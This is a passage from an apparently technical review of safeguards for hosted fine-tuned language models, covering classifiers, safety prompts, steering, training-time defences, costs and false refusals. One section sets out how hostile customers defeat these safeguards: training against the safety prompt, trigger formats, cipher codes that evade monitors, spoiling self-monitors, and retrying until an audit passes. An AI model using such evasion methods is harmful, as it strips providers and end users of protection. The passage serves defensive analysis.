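| AdvBench | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| BeaverTails | 53.6% | 0.1% |

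The comparison is unfair to Llama Guard in two ways, and the BeaverTails row is the worst affected.

The columns appear to measure different things. Llama Guard's number is the share of harmful requests that it failed to flag. HyperSafe's numbers match the harmful-response rates of the whole system, where the classifier must miss a request and the tuned model must then answer it harmfully. Without a filter, the tuned Llama models answered an average of 22.4% of BeaverTails requests harmfully, and the worst of them 41.7%. Adding Llama Guard could not have raised this to 53.6%. If the tuned models answered the requests that Llama Guard missed harmfully at their average rates, the combined rates would be about 1.5% on AdvBench and on HEx-PHI, and 12% on BeaverTails, which is still worse than HyperSafe, but by much less.

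The other problem is that HyperSafe's side networks and Llama Guard learned different definitions of harm. The side networks were trained on BeaverTails, and the test prompts, though different from the training prompts, came from the same collection. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 categories of harm, including "Controversial Topics, Politics" and "Non-Violent Unethical Behavior". The default categories in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* have no real equivalent for either. The closest one on politics covers false information about how elections work. A request for help with deceiving a friend could be harmful under the BeaverTails categories and acceptable under Meta's.

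The labels in BeaverTails also apply to question-and-answer pairs, not to questions alone. Ji and colleagues had a weakly protected model, Alpaca-7B, answer each question several times, and annotators judged whether each pair was safe as a whole, so the same question can appear in both safe and unsafe pairs. Two annotators agreed on the label about 82% of the time. A classifier given only the question cannot recover those labels reliably, and a near-perfect score suggests that it flags almost everything that resembles a BeaverTails question.

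Meta also leaves rival classifiers out of its model card, which NVIDIA reproduces, because their safety policies usually differ from the one Llama Guard was trained on. Meta lets operators rewrite the category descriptions in the classifier's prompt, so a fairer test would give it the BeaverTails categories first. On Meta's own English test, which scores answers rather than requests, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe content and wrongly flagged 11% of safe content.

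HyperSafe's developers call AdvBench and HEx-PHI the more appropriate comparison because neither classifier was trained on them. HyperSafe's advantage there is probably real, but it is less clear that it comes from building a classifier for each model. When the developers removed the calibration prompts from the customer's field, average accuracy on four Llama tasks fell only from 61.6% to 60.1%, and harmful responses rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. A side network generated for a LoRA-tuned model also worked unchanged on a fully fine-tuned version of the same model. The missing experiment would train a single side network on all 18 datasets and use it for every customer. If it did nearly as well, a provider could drop the hypernetwork.

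### Harmful data, disguised requests and sensitive questions

All 22 datasets in HyperSafe's appendix are ordinary public ones, so the experiments cover honest customers but not careless or hostile ones. A model tuned on harmful examples would give the hypernetwork a fingerprint unlike any it was trained on. The harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues measured persists after such tuning, so a generated side network might still work, but nobody has shown that it uses that signal.

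The three sets of test requests are mostly blunt questions. HyperSafe's developers tested neither optimised attack strings like GCG's nor requests that hide their purpose in a story or an argument. The nearest evidence comes from Latent Guard, a much simpler classifier by Zhao and colleagues. At each layer, it checks whether the activation at the end of the user's message is closer to the average for harmful requests or to the average for harmless ones, and then averages the result over all layers. It needs only 100 examples of each kind and no training. They tested it on difficult requests, including jailbreaks that had already worked on the model in question, and compared it with Llama Guard 3. The figures are the percentages that each classifier judged correctly for two starting models that no customer had tuned:

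| Requests | Llama 3: Latent Guard | Llama 3: Llama Guard 3 | Qwen2: Latent Guard | Qwen2: Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised attack strings | 91.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| Persuasive rewording | 65.0 | 6.8 | 75.0 | 17.8 |
| Jailbreak templates | 100.0 | 50.0 | 53.5 | 91.4 |
| Plain harmful requests that the model had accepted | 59.3 | 37.3 | 54.6 | 59.4 |
| Harmless requests that the model had refused | 78.5 | 50.0 | 91.6 | 50.0 |

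Reading activations clearly helps catch harmful requests that have been persuasively reworded to look harmless, but Latent Guard still missed a quarter to a third of them. It also missed more than 40% of the plain harmful requests that the models had accepted. HyperSafe's side networks are larger and trained, so they may do better, but a provider shouldn't expect miss rates close to zero on these requests.

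The most important untested case for honest customers is harmless requests that sound harmful. The side networks learned to tell provocative questions from ordinary task prompts such as maths problems or news articles, and the accuracy scores can reveal false refusals only on the same sort of task prompt. A nurse who asks a medical assistant which dose of a painkiller is fatal falls between these two groups. The Llama starting model answered 4.0% of requests harmfully on both BeaverTails and HEx-PHI, while the tuned models with HyperSafe averaged 0.1% and 0.0%, so the system is stricter than the behaviour it is supposed to restore, and some of that extra strictness may fall on people like the nurse. A test on XSTest would take little effort and would largely show whether HyperSafe refuses such requests.

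### Filtering requests and restoring refusals

HyperSafe's developers describe it as restoring safe behaviour, but the tuned model is exactly as willing to answer harmful requests as before. For any kind of harmful request, the system's harmful-response rate is

m × h

where m is the share of such requests that the classifier misses and h is the share of the missed requests that the tuned model answers harmfully. A safety prompt or steering lowers h. A classifier lowers only m, so the damage from each mistake depends on how much tuning has weakened the model.

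How often a tuned model answers harmfully when the classifier misses a request varies widely between customers, and average rates near zero on familiar requests do not show this difference. Without a filter, the Llama model tuned on AG News answered 0.8% of AdvBench requests harmfully, and the one tuned on OpenHermes answered 85.6%. If the classifier missed a tenth of some new kind of request, and the two models treated those requests as they treated AdvBench, the first customer's product would answer fewer than one in a thousand harmfully and the second customer's more than one in twelve. If an end user found a wording that the classifier always missed, the second product would comply about 86% of the time.

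In exchange, the filter doesn't change the answers to requests it doesn't flag, which neither a safety prompt nor constant steering can guarantee. It also doesn't require the tuned model to have kept any tendency to refuse.

A classifier that reads only the request also makes cruder decisions than a model that can still refuse. Ji and colleagues argue that rejecting every question that looks harmful makes an assistant unhelpful, because a good answer can often remove the danger. For example, someone who asks how to get revenge on a colleague could get advice about making a complaint. Meta's model card similarly notes that checking answers instead of requests gives the model a chance to answer an unsafe request safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking requests reduced violations more than checking answers did, but it also caused more refusals.

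Checking answers would cover cases where a badly tuned model gives a harmful answer to a harmless request, which HyperSafe can't catch. If a tutoring model gave dangerous instructions in reply to an ordinary chemistry question, the question would pass HyperSafe's check, because the side network classifies the request before the model writes anything.

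## How customers can defeat serving-time safeguards

HyperSafe's developers tested only models tuned by honest customers, as did most researchers who studied safety prompts and steering. A hostile customer tunes the model to get past the safeguard, and tries again if the first job fails. Its chance of success depends on which parts of the service it controls.

| Stage | Customer controls | Provider controls |
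|---|---|---|
| Tuning | The examples, a few settings, the number of jobs | The training objective, added safety examples, the weights |
| Serving | The system prompt and the requests | The template, the safety prompt, steering, the classifier, the release of each answer |
| Account | The identity it presents, the number of accounts it opens | The logs, usage limits, suspension |

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) assumes much the same division. Its attacker can upload data and start jobs but cannot change the model's architecture, loss function or optimisation, so the attack has to work through the training data. Training adapts a model to whatever is present during training, so if the provider adds a safeguard only at serving, the customer has to imitate it in the training examples or learn about it by trial and error.

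### When training has taught the model to ignore the safety prompt

A safety prompt works only if the model still treats it as a reason to refuse. Honest customers can accidentally weaken this response by including the prompt in their training data. In Lyu and colleagues' maths experiment, the harmful-response rate was 18.08% when the training data contained the prompt and 1.08% when it did not. A hostile customer could do this deliberately without knowing the exact wording, because all prompts that ask for refusals mean roughly the same thing.

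When Wang and colleagues replaced their random prefix with Meta's public safety prompt, the rate rose from 3.64% to 7.64%. The harmful examples in that test included nothing to counter the prompt, so the 7.64% applies to a customer who doesn't know which prompt the provider uses. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for a customer who does.

The random prefix is hard to guess, but it works only if the customer never sees it. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) lists system prompt theft among the abuses that a provider has to expect. The provider can search every answer for the prefix before sending it. Because the prefix is 150 random tokens, this search will almost never block a harmless answer, but it will miss a copy that the model has rewritten or encoded.

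The customer may also leave the safety prompt alone and train the model to comply with harmful requests only in a setting that the customer supplies. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tuned eight hostile models from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and all eight got past its existing defences. Many of the models looked fairly safe on a standard set of harmful requests but answered harmfully when the requests took the form used in training. The customer writes the system prompt and the requests, so they can always use that form. A safety prompt tested only on plain harmful requests could therefore look effective on such a model and still fail when the attacker uses the form from training.

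### When refusal no longer depends on the steered direction

Steering works only if pushing activations along the refusal direction still produces refusals after hostile fine-tuning, and the evidence for this is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found the signals for harmfulness and refusal largely intact in models tuned on harmful examples, but Siu and colleagues recovered only some of the lost refusals in deliberately uncensored models.

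A safeguard that steers activations along one direction may miss some harmful behaviour, according to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025). Youstra and colleagues tuned copies of Llama-3.1-70B and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to recognise harmful requests. They then removed the direction the probe had used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this 500 times. Roughly the first 100 probes were nearly perfect, and the probes stayed better than chance until about the 300th. The researchers conclude that harmfulness occupies many directions.

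That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment. A probe can detect harmfulness along a direction that has no effect on whether the model refuses. Youstra and colleagues did steer along several of the directions, and the model then gave hacking instructions that it would normally withhold. This shows that those directions influence behaviour, but the experiment tested only the removal of refusals. Whether a customer could shift refusal away from the direction that a provider steers remains untested.

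A hosted customer would find it hard to defeat activation steering deliberately, because it cannot add a term about activations to the training objective. But if the starting model has open weights, the customer can compute the steering direction independently. If fine-tuning had reversed the refusal signal, SPECTRA's edit, unlike constant steering, would push the model toward compliance.

### When harmful requests do not look harmful

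A request classifier can block only what it recognises. Researchers have shown that a customer can use harmless-looking examples to teach a model a private code, then exchange harmful requests and answers in that code. Youstra and colleagues built a benchmark of seven such codes and compared four monitors on it. The table gives each monitor's lowest and highest scores. The last column covers models that were tuned on ordinary data and given both harmless and plainly harmful requests.

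| Monitor | Coded harmful requests caught | Correct decisions on ordinary tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.0–0.2% | 65.9–99.8% |
| A separate Claude model, told to watch for codes | 45.8–100% | 83.0–99.7% |
| The tuned model, judging its own input | 87.4–99.9% | 86.0–99.9% |
| A probe on the tuned model's activations | 96.8–100% | 99.6–100% |

A classifier that reads only text has access only to the coded text. The tuned model has to process the meaning of the request to answer it, and its activations reflect that meaning, so the probe can catch requests that the moderation tool cannot. This is an argument for classifiers that read activations.

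The probe needed coded examples in its own training, though. When Youstra and colleagues trained it only on plain text, it did poorly on unfamiliar codes, and adding a single family of codes improved it greatly. The side networks in *HyperSafe* (2026) learned from plainly worded questions, so on this evidence they would probably miss many coded requests. Li and colleagues similarly note that a defence relying on known harmful samples may fail or even backfire if those samples don't match what the attacker wants.

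Youstra and colleagues call the self-judging model an untrusted monitor, because the customer chooses its fine-tuning data and can pick examples that spoil its judgement. No customer in their tests tried this, which may explain the model's fairly good scores. A probe or side network that reads the tuned model's activations faces a milder version of the same risk. Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe against a customer who knew about it, or against a published attack that hides information in the wording of harmless answers.

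### Defences that act during training

The best tests against persistent customers come from defences that act before or during tuning. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary tasks mixed with harmful examples and compared their own method with four others. These are averages over four tasks after 20 epochs:

| Defence | When it acts | Harmful-response rate | Task score |
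|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 70.7% | 78.1 |
| Vaccine | Before the customer's job | 62.5% | 73.3 |
| Booster | Before the customer's job | 62.3% | 73.7 |
| Lisa | During the job | 52.5% | 73.5 |
| DeepAlign | During the job | 25.1% | 76.0 |
| Safety Anchor | During the job | 5.7% | 78.2 |

None of the five defences acts at serving time. Vaccine and Booster prepare the starting model to withstand later tuning, and Lisa keeps the weights near their starting values. DeepAlign, the objective from Qi, Panda and colleagues, keeps the first few tokens of an answer close to the starting model's behaviour.

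Safety Anchor adds a penalty to the customer's training objective:

L = L_customer + λ · (1/K) Σ ‖h(x_k) − h₀(x_k)‖²

Each x_k is one of K harmful questions that the provider keeps, such as how to make a bomb. h₀(x_k) is the starting model's final-layer activation at the last token of that question, and h(x_k) is the same activation in the model being tuned. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model computes the first token of its answer directly from this activation, so keeping it close to its starting value preserves the opening of a refusal.

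The harmful-response rate was 76.8% with the penalty at layer 2, 55.9% at layer 30, and 5.8% at layer 32, the last layer. Lu and colleagues think training used the layers after the penalty to rebuild the harmful answer, which it could not do when no layers remained. The other defences failed in a similar way. In one run, the harmful-response rate rose from 8% to 73% while a penalty on weight changes kept the model at almost the same distance from its starting weights. In another, it rose from 12% to 59% while the average shift in activations barely changed. A provider that monitors how far a tuned model has moved would not have detected either increase.

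Lu and colleagues then extended training to 50 epochs on one task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Some defences had failed by the fifth epoch, while Safety Anchor remained effective through all 50. They also state that existing defences exceed a harmful-response rate of 30% within ten epochs, but their table shows DeepAlign at 25.9% after twenty epochs on the same task, so that can't be true of all existing defences.

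The test favours Safety Anchor in some ways. The training attack, the test questions and the judge all came from BeaverTails. To explain why so few questions are enough, Lu and colleagues show that unseen harmful questions produce activations close to the anchor's and harmless ones do not. But the harmless ones were film reviews, which are easy to tell apart from harmful questions. A coded request might produce activations far from the anchor's, and the method would then work only on requests that look harmful, like the classifier. Lu and colleagues state that the method does not protect against jailbreaks at serving time.

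A test at fifty epochs also covers only one training budget. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six defences on four models and found that harmfulness rose in all 72 defended runs as the same attack continued. According to the paper, resistance at one budget is no evidence of resistance at a larger one. The paper assumes that the attacker sets the budget after the model's release, but in a hosted service the provider sets it and can cap a model's total training across successive jobs.

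Hosting also removes other attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests a trained-in defence called PATCHER against four kinds of attack by people who know about it. One kind varies the training settings and another changes the loss function. A hosted customer controls few of the training settings and cannot change the loss function.

Safety Anchor shows that training gets around constraints that affect it, unless they sit at the very end of the model. A serving-time safeguard does not affect training, so the customer's job does not learn to evade it. The customer can still discover the safeguard by running a job, sending requests, looking at the answers and running another job.

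### The provider's replies

A provider can slow this process by keeping its safety prompt secret and changing it. If the provider adds the prompt only at serving time, it can replace the prompt without retraining the model. But Lyu and colleagues' tests with reworded prompts suggest that new wording does little good if the customer has trained the model against the prompt's meaning. If a random prefix used in training leaks, replacing it requires another training run, because the model responds only to the string it was trained on.

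Providers have good reason to limit repeated jobs, because a customer who can keep trying is likely to get a hostile model past an audit. Egler and colleagues gave an auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, the training file, the starting model and the tuned model, and asked it to rate the risk of each job before release. It detected the attack in 56.2% of audits of hostile models, at a false-positive rate of about 1% (a rough figure from 100 audits of only five harmless models). If each attempt faced that detection rate independently, a customer would get at least one model through with probability 1 − 0.562ⁿ after n jobs, which is 44% after one job, 82% after three and 94% after five. Real attempts aren't independent, since the agent caught some attacks much more often than others, but a provider that lets customers retry freely after an alarm still loses most of the audit's protection.

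Blocking an account at the first alarm would limit a hostile customer to that 44% chance, but it would also block some honest customers. An honest customer who runs 20 jobs would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. If one job in a thousand were hostile, about 19 of every 20 alarms would be false. An alarm should therefore pause further jobs and trigger a human review, not close the account automatically.

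**Checking answers as well as requests** helps when a customer has found a harmless-looking wording that produces a harmful answer, because an independent classifier can check the answer itself. It doesn't help if the answer is also in code. A provider could treat unreadable answers as suspicious, and Lee's list of defences includes a filter on how improbable a text is. Such a filter would catch crude codes but miss those that resemble ordinary prose. It would also flag legitimate products, because honest customers tune models on protein sequences and rare languages. Egler and colleagues' agent sometimes gave high risk scores to a harmless model tuned on Kashmiri.

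**Verifying identity** matters mainly because a new account gives a hostile customer the same fresh chance as a new job, so the formula above applies equally to n accounts with one job each. Lee assumes, without measuring it, that payment and identity checks would keep hostile accounts to a few per cent at most. As evidence against this assumption, Lee cites Anthropic's disclosure that three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Those companies were well funded and had a commercial motive, and identity checks probably deter a lone customer far better. The checks also provide little information about end users, who may be hostile even when the verified customer is honest.

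Suspending accounts is the most forceful response, but it depends on finding the right accounts. Lee trained a detector on simulated usage records from an imaginary AI company, where about 98% of sessions were harmless. The detector scored 0.993 against the true labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.313 against the delayed and noisy labels that a real safety team would have. Lee concludes that the detector was more accurate than the noisy labels. Lee could check this because the simulation included the true labels, but a real provider would have only the noisy ones and couldn't tell a good detector from a bad one. The 0.993 is also weak evidence that the detector would work on real accounts, because it learned patterns that Lee had written into the simulation.

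Lee's detector looks at whole sessions because a single suspicious request may come from a curious researcher or a typing mistake. For tuned models, a provider has more evidence, including the training file, earlier jobs and the results of each safety test, but it still has to find out who is responsible. Lee cites an experiment with decoy servers in which attackers first used an exposed credential within nine minutes, so a suspension may punish a customer whose key was stolen. Replacing the key and pausing the tuned model is a better first step because it stops the misuse whoever is responsible.

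### Correcting a failure after release

The provider can respond in all these ways because it keeps the tuned model on its own machines. When someone finds a way past a safeguard, the provider can change the safety prompt, the steering strength or the classifier's threshold, and the change takes effect on the next request. Lee points out that fixing a fault in the weights, by contrast, requires an expensive new training run. If none of this works, the provider can stop serving the model, and the hostile customer then has to get another fine-tuning job past the checks.

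A provider that has kept its logs could also decode old conversations, because it holds the training file that taught the model the private code. Egler and colleagues' agent learned such codes from the training examples and used them to question the model. The provider could then find out what the customer obtained and search for other accounts that use the same code.

A steering strength or threshold that suits one customer's model can ruin another's, so a provider that changes either in response to an attack needs to test the change on the other tuned models before applying it to them. The provider also has to notice that the safeguard has failed, which may take a long time if the customer keeps quiet and sends few requests. Correcting the safeguard does not take back harmful answers the customer has already received.

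## What serving-time safeguards cost

A safeguard that a provider can adjust after release adds computing overhead to every request, whereas screening a file adds it only once. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) compares the overhead of several steering methods, separating it into one-time training, set-up for each new use, and processing for each generated token. The same breakdown suits safety prompts and classifiers.

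Suppose an 8-billion-parameter tuned model receives one million requests a month, about one every 2.6 seconds. Each request averages 500 input tokens before the provider adds a 150-token safety prompt, the same length as the secret prefix that Wang and colleagues used.

### 150 tokens on every request

The safety prompt adds 150 million input tokens a month. At $0.20 per million input tokens, that costs $30, on top of $100 for the customer's own input. Prompt caching lowers the cost. When many requests begin with the same text, the server can store its intermediate results for that text and reuse them. If cached tokens cost a quarter of the normal price, the safety prompt costs $7.50 a month. (Both prices are round assumptions for the example, and a provider should substitute its own.)

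The discount depends on where the safety text sits in the request. A server can reuse stored results only up to the point where two requests first differ, so a safety prompt at the very start gets the full discount. A reminder after the user's message costs full price every time. The Self-Reminder template, which did very well in Lyu and colleagues' maths experiment, includes such a reminder.

The compute and memory that a safety prompt requires also depend on traffic. Each tuned model computes different results for the same prompt, so the server has to store a separate set for each one, at about 20 MB per set for models built like Llama 3 8B. A single model with a million requests a month uses its stored results constantly. If the same requests were spread evenly over 1,000 tuned models, each would receive one every 43 minutes, and the server would have to either hold 20 GB of results between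 requests or compute them again.

For the provider, the safety prompt adds computing time. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so this one performs about 16 billion per token and 2.4 trillion each time it processes the prompt. Without caching, a GPU that sustained 100 trillion operations a second would need 6.7 hours a month for this work.

Any loss of quality is likely to cost much more. The 3.4 points of accuracy that the safety prompt cost in Lyu and colleagues' maths experiment would mean about 34,000 more wrong answers over a million maths requests. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, measured a similar loss on general instructions in nine models that no customer had tuned. They compared each model's answers with and without a safeguard, on a scale where 50 means no difference. Self-Reminder scored below 50 on eight of the nine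 models, and 39.4 on Llama 3 8B. (The results for two of the nine are almost identical in every column, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.)

### When screening costs less

Screening becomes cheaper than a safety prompt once the tuned model has received

N = (T · p_s + R) / (150 · p)

requests. T is the number of tokens in the customer's file, p_s the price of screening one token, R the cost of human review, and p the price of one safety-prompt token.

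For a file of 1,000 records with 500 tokens each, T is 500,000. If screening costs the same per token as the safety prompt and nobody reviews the result, the price cancels out and N is 3,333, or less than two and a half hours of traffic. With caching, N is 13,333, or about ten hours.

Human review changes the result more than caching does. If a reviewer who costs $30 an hour spends a minute on each of ten flagged records, screening costs $5.10 instead of $0.10. The break-even point then rises to 170,000 requests without caching and 680,000 with it, about 20 days of traffic. Very large files raise it further. Google accepts up to ten million examples, and at 500 tokens each, the automatic scan alone would cost $1,000, as much as the uncached safety prompt costs over 33 million requests.

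At the other extreme, many tuned models receive little traffic. If a model answers 1,000 requests before its customer abandons it, the safety prompt costs three cents in total. For such models the prompt is cheaper than any scan, and it also addresses the damage that harmless training data can do, which a scan cannot find.

### Steering is cheap arithmetic in awkward software

Adding a 4,096-number vector at one layer takes 4,096 additions per token, about one for every four million operations the model already performs. Steering all 32 layers this way would add less than 0.001% to the model's work. AlphaSteer multiplies each activation by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which takes about 34 million operations per token, or 0.2% of the model's work, for each steered layer.

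Measured slowdowns are often much larger, because ordinary steering code interferes with how servers run the GPU. A model runs as a sequence of many small GPU programs, which the CPU launches one by one by default. Serving engines such as vLLM, which is open-source and widely used, record this sequence in advance as a "CUDA graph" that the GPU replays without waiting for the CPU. The recording fixes the data's shape and memory addresses. Ordinary steering code interrupts the model between two layers to run Python on the CPU, which the recording doesn't allow, so the engine goes back to launching programs one by one.

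How much speed is lost without CUDA graphs depends on the GPU. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that they made Qwen-2.5-7B 1.26 times as fast on an H100, a top data-centre GPU, when it served one request at a time. They removed about 3 milliseconds from a step of about 15. On the much slower L4, the speedup was only 1.03 times. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), steering raised the time per token on an H100 from about 10 to about 15 milliseconds, and the gap widened when the server handled more requests at once.

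Two groups have built steering into vLLM. Xu, Mei and colleagues (*EasySteer*, 2025) tested theirs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Blum, Silberstein and David (*OrigaMI*, 2026) ran theirs on models of up to 123 billion parameters and compared it with TransformerLens and NNsight, two popular research tools.

| Software | What it steered | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | One layer, Llama-3.1-8B | 443% more time between tokens |
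| NNsight | One layer, Llama-3.1-8B | 154% more time between tokens |
| OrigaMI | One layer, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2% more time between tokens |
| EasySteer | One layer, 1.5B model | 10.3% less throughput on short answers, 4.2% on long ones |
| EasySteer | All 28 layers, 1.5B model | 12.3% less throughput on short answers, 6.5% on long ones |

In the EasySteer rows, most of the throughput loss comes from intervening at all. Steering 28 layers instead of one multiplies the arithmetic by 28 but lowers throughput on short answers by only two more percentage points. The same fixed delay would presumably be a smaller share of the total time on an 8-billion-parameter model.

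OrigaMI avoids most of the delay by compiling the steering step into the CUDA graph before the server starts. Across four models and nine uses, including conditional refusal steering, it lost 1.84% of throughput on average. Blum and colleagues found that a newer EasySteer mode, which also uses the full graph, was about as fast as OrigaMI for steering with a single vector. For more complicated interventions, EasySteer falls back to a mode that can lose up to 39% of throughput. These are the developers' own benchmarks of a prototype, but the explanation fits the independent measurements of CUDA graphs.

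For the example model, steering in a well-built server might use 1 or 2% of capacity, less than an uncached safety prompt uses. A provider that runs research code in production could need several times as many GPUs.

### A different vector for each customer

A hosted service usually keeps one copy of the starting model in memory, loads many customers' adapters beside it, and processes different customers' requests together. At each step, the serving engine packs tokens from all current requests into one table, with a row for each token. Adapter-serving software such as S-LoRA and Punica already applies the right adapter to each row.

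Steering likewise requires the server to keep the vectors at fixed addresses on the GPU and track which vector, strength and layer apply to each row. The server also has to store prompt results separately for requests that receive different steering, because steering changes those results. Memory is not an obstacle, since 5,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers take about 41 MB at two bytes per number.

Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *vLLM Hook v1* that standard vLLM doesn't let operators read or change the model's internal states. Their plug-in, developed at IBM, lets operators do both and set the steering method, strength, layers and vector separately for each request. By default, it works inside the CUDA graph. The paper describes the slowdown as small but gives no figure.

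OrigaMI instead has the operator define a set of small programs ("apps") before the server starts, each with its own vector. To select among them, the server holds one bit for each pair of request and app. This suits a provider that steers every customer with the starting model's refusal direction, because it needs only one app for each layer in use. It looks less suitable if every customer needs a separate vector, because thousands of apps would each add work to the graph. Six active apps of various kinds reduced throughput by 9.7%.

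Switching an existing app on or off takes microseconds, whereas restarting vLLM to change its graph takes 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and interrupts every request in progress. A provider that expects to need stronger steering during an attack should therefore load it in advance. OrigaMI can't yet run different apps on requests that share stored prompt results. This mainly prevents a provider from steering some requests to one tuned model more strongly than others, because customers with different adapters don't share stored results. Blum and colleagues say that production use would need stricter memory isolation between apps.

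Chhabra and colleagues' weight edit needs no new software if the provider stores it in the customer's adapter. This would raise the adapter's rank, the width of its two thin matrices, by one, so a rank-16 adapter would become rank 17. The provider would have to reserve slightly more memory for each adapter or tune at rank 15 to leave room for the edit.

### The size of a classifier

HyperSafe tuned its models with rank-16 adapters on all linear layers, which add about 42 million parameters to a model shaped like Llama 3 8B. The side network is 3 to 4% of the model's size, or 240 to 320 million parameters, making it six to eight times as large as the adapters. A separate guard model such as Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, is larger than the 8B model it would protect.

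| Component | Parameters | Memory at two bytes each | GPU time for a million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-16 adapter | 42 million | 84 MB | 0.1 hours |
| HyperSafe side network | 240–320 million | 480–640 MB | 0.7–0.9 hours |
| Tuned model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 22 hours |
| Guard model | 12 billion | 24 GB | 33 hours |

The last column counts only the 500 input tokens of each request, at 100 trillion operations a second. By that measure, checking a request with the guard model takes more computing than processing it with the tuned model or processing the uncached safety prompt. Checking answers with the guard as well takes still more.

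When more than about 50 tuned models are loaded at once, their side networks take up more memory than one shared guard model. Side networks for 1,000 models take 480 to 640 GB. A provider could load them only when requests arrive, but this would add a delay.

HyperSafe notes that harmless requests need no extra computation per generated token, but reading the tuned model's activations raises the same software problem as steering. The tuned model also has to process a harmful prompt before the side network can reject it, so a refusal saves only the computation needed to generate the answer.

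### Thousands of tuned models

Set-up time that looks trivial for one model matters more when a provider hosts thousands. In *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) designed a steering method, SafetyLock, mainly to reduce this time. For each starting model, SafetyLock computes vectors once, for the attention heads (subunits of a layer) that best separate safe from unsafe answers. It then copies them to every model tuned from that starting model. The researchers also timed two ways of retraining a tuned Llama 3 8B. The last column extends these times, and HyperSafe's, to 5,000 tuned models.

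| Safeguard | Work for each starting model | Work for each tuned model | Total for 5,000 tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | 2–10 minutes | Under 0.01 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| HyperSafe | 18 tuned models, 18 side networks and a hypernetwork | Under 1 minute on one GPU | Under 83 GPU-hours |
| Retraining on safety examples | None | 13 minutes | About 1,080 GPU-hours |
| Preference training | None | 127 minutes | About 10,600 GPU-hours |

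SafetyLock is fast, and its safety results are encouraging. They also cover larger models than most steering studies do. In models fine-tuned on Alpaca, it cut the harmful-response rate on the 2023 set of 330 requests from 30.61% to 5.15% for Llama 3 70B and from 49.09% to 5.15% for the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2. For Llama 3 8B, Zhu and colleagues report a drop from 54.24% to 0.03%. The 0.03% must be a mistake, since one harmful answer in 330 is already 0.30%.

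They argue that providers need no recalibration because tuning barely changes the relevant activations, which they illustrate with one attention head. Chhabra and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, and they call for selecting the layer on each tuned model. Testing 25 eligible layers at five token positions, with 96 short prompts for each combination, takes 12,000 passes through the model. At 50 tokens per pass, this would take under two minutes on the assumed GPU, or about 130 GPU-hours for 5,000 models. That computing is affordable, but someone also has to examine the models for which the selection gives a poor result, and that labour probably costs more.

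A provider has to repeat the work for each new starting model. To use HyperSafe with five starting models, it would have to tune 90 models and train 90 side networks before protecting any customers, then do another 18 of each whenever it replaced a starting model. Customers' tuned models don't automatically move to the new starting model, so the provider also has to maintain the old safeguards until the last of those tuned models is retired.

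### Ten thousand refusals a month

If a safeguard wrongly refuses 1% of a million harmless requests, 10,000 people a month don't get the answer that the customer's product promised them. Measured rates vary widely around that figure:

| Safeguard and test | Additional refusals of harmless requests | Per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Chhabra and colleagues' edit, average of five models | 0.2 points | 2,000 |
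| The same edit, worst model | 1.3 points | 13,000 |
| SafetyLock, 500 Alpaca requests | 1.3 points | 13,000 |
| HyperSafe, AG News (estimated from lost accuracy) | About 4 points | 40,000 |
| HyperSafe, Dolly (estimated from lost accuracy) | About 9 points | 90,000 |
| Constant steering, average of five models | 94.0 points | 940,000 |

The SafetyLock row is based on six or seven requests, so it is very rough. All of these tests used ordinary requests. If a fifth of the harmless requests from a hospital, a criminal lawyer or a security company sound harmful, and the safeguard refuses 5% of those, that also makes 10,000 refusals a month. But these would be refusals to answer the questions that the customer tuned the model to answer.

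False refusals soon cost more than the safeguard itself. If one false refusal in a hundred led to a support request that cost $5 to handle, 10,000 false refusals a month would cost $500, nearly 17 times the cost of the uncached safety prompt and five times the customer's input bill. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a safeguard that caught all of them would refuse ten harmless requests for each harmful one. A customer that sees this in its logs may well conclude that the service is broken and take its data to a provider with fewer safeguards, or to an open-weight model with none.

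A provider could reduce the loss by offering approved customers a weaker setting, as Microsoft and Amazon already do with their content filters. It would need staff to review applications and serving software that can set a different steering strength or classifier threshold for each customer.

### Changes that the customer did not order

Customers pay for tuning to get particular behaviour, and they usually test the result before building on it. With a hidden safety prompt or steering vector, the model that answers their end users may differ from the one they tested. Ko and colleagues present the ability to change a running model as an advantage, because taking it down for retraining would badly disrupt its users. But it also means that a customer's product can change overnight with no new version number.

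If the provider charges for the safety prompt, the customer can detect the addition because each request is billed for 150 more input tokens than the customer sent. If the provider doesn't charge for it, the provider pays $30 a month for this customer, or $150,000 a month for 5,000 customers with the same traffic.

A provider has good reason to keep the wording of a safety prompt secret from hostile customers, but not to hide that it uses a safeguard. It could tell customers that a safeguard is in place, number each version, publish the measured rate of false refusals, and announce changes in advance except during an attack. Honest customers could then tell when a safeguard change caused a sudden drop in quality, and a hostile customer would learn little that it couldn't find out with a few hundred requests.

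## Testing a tuned model as served and choosing which safeguards to combine

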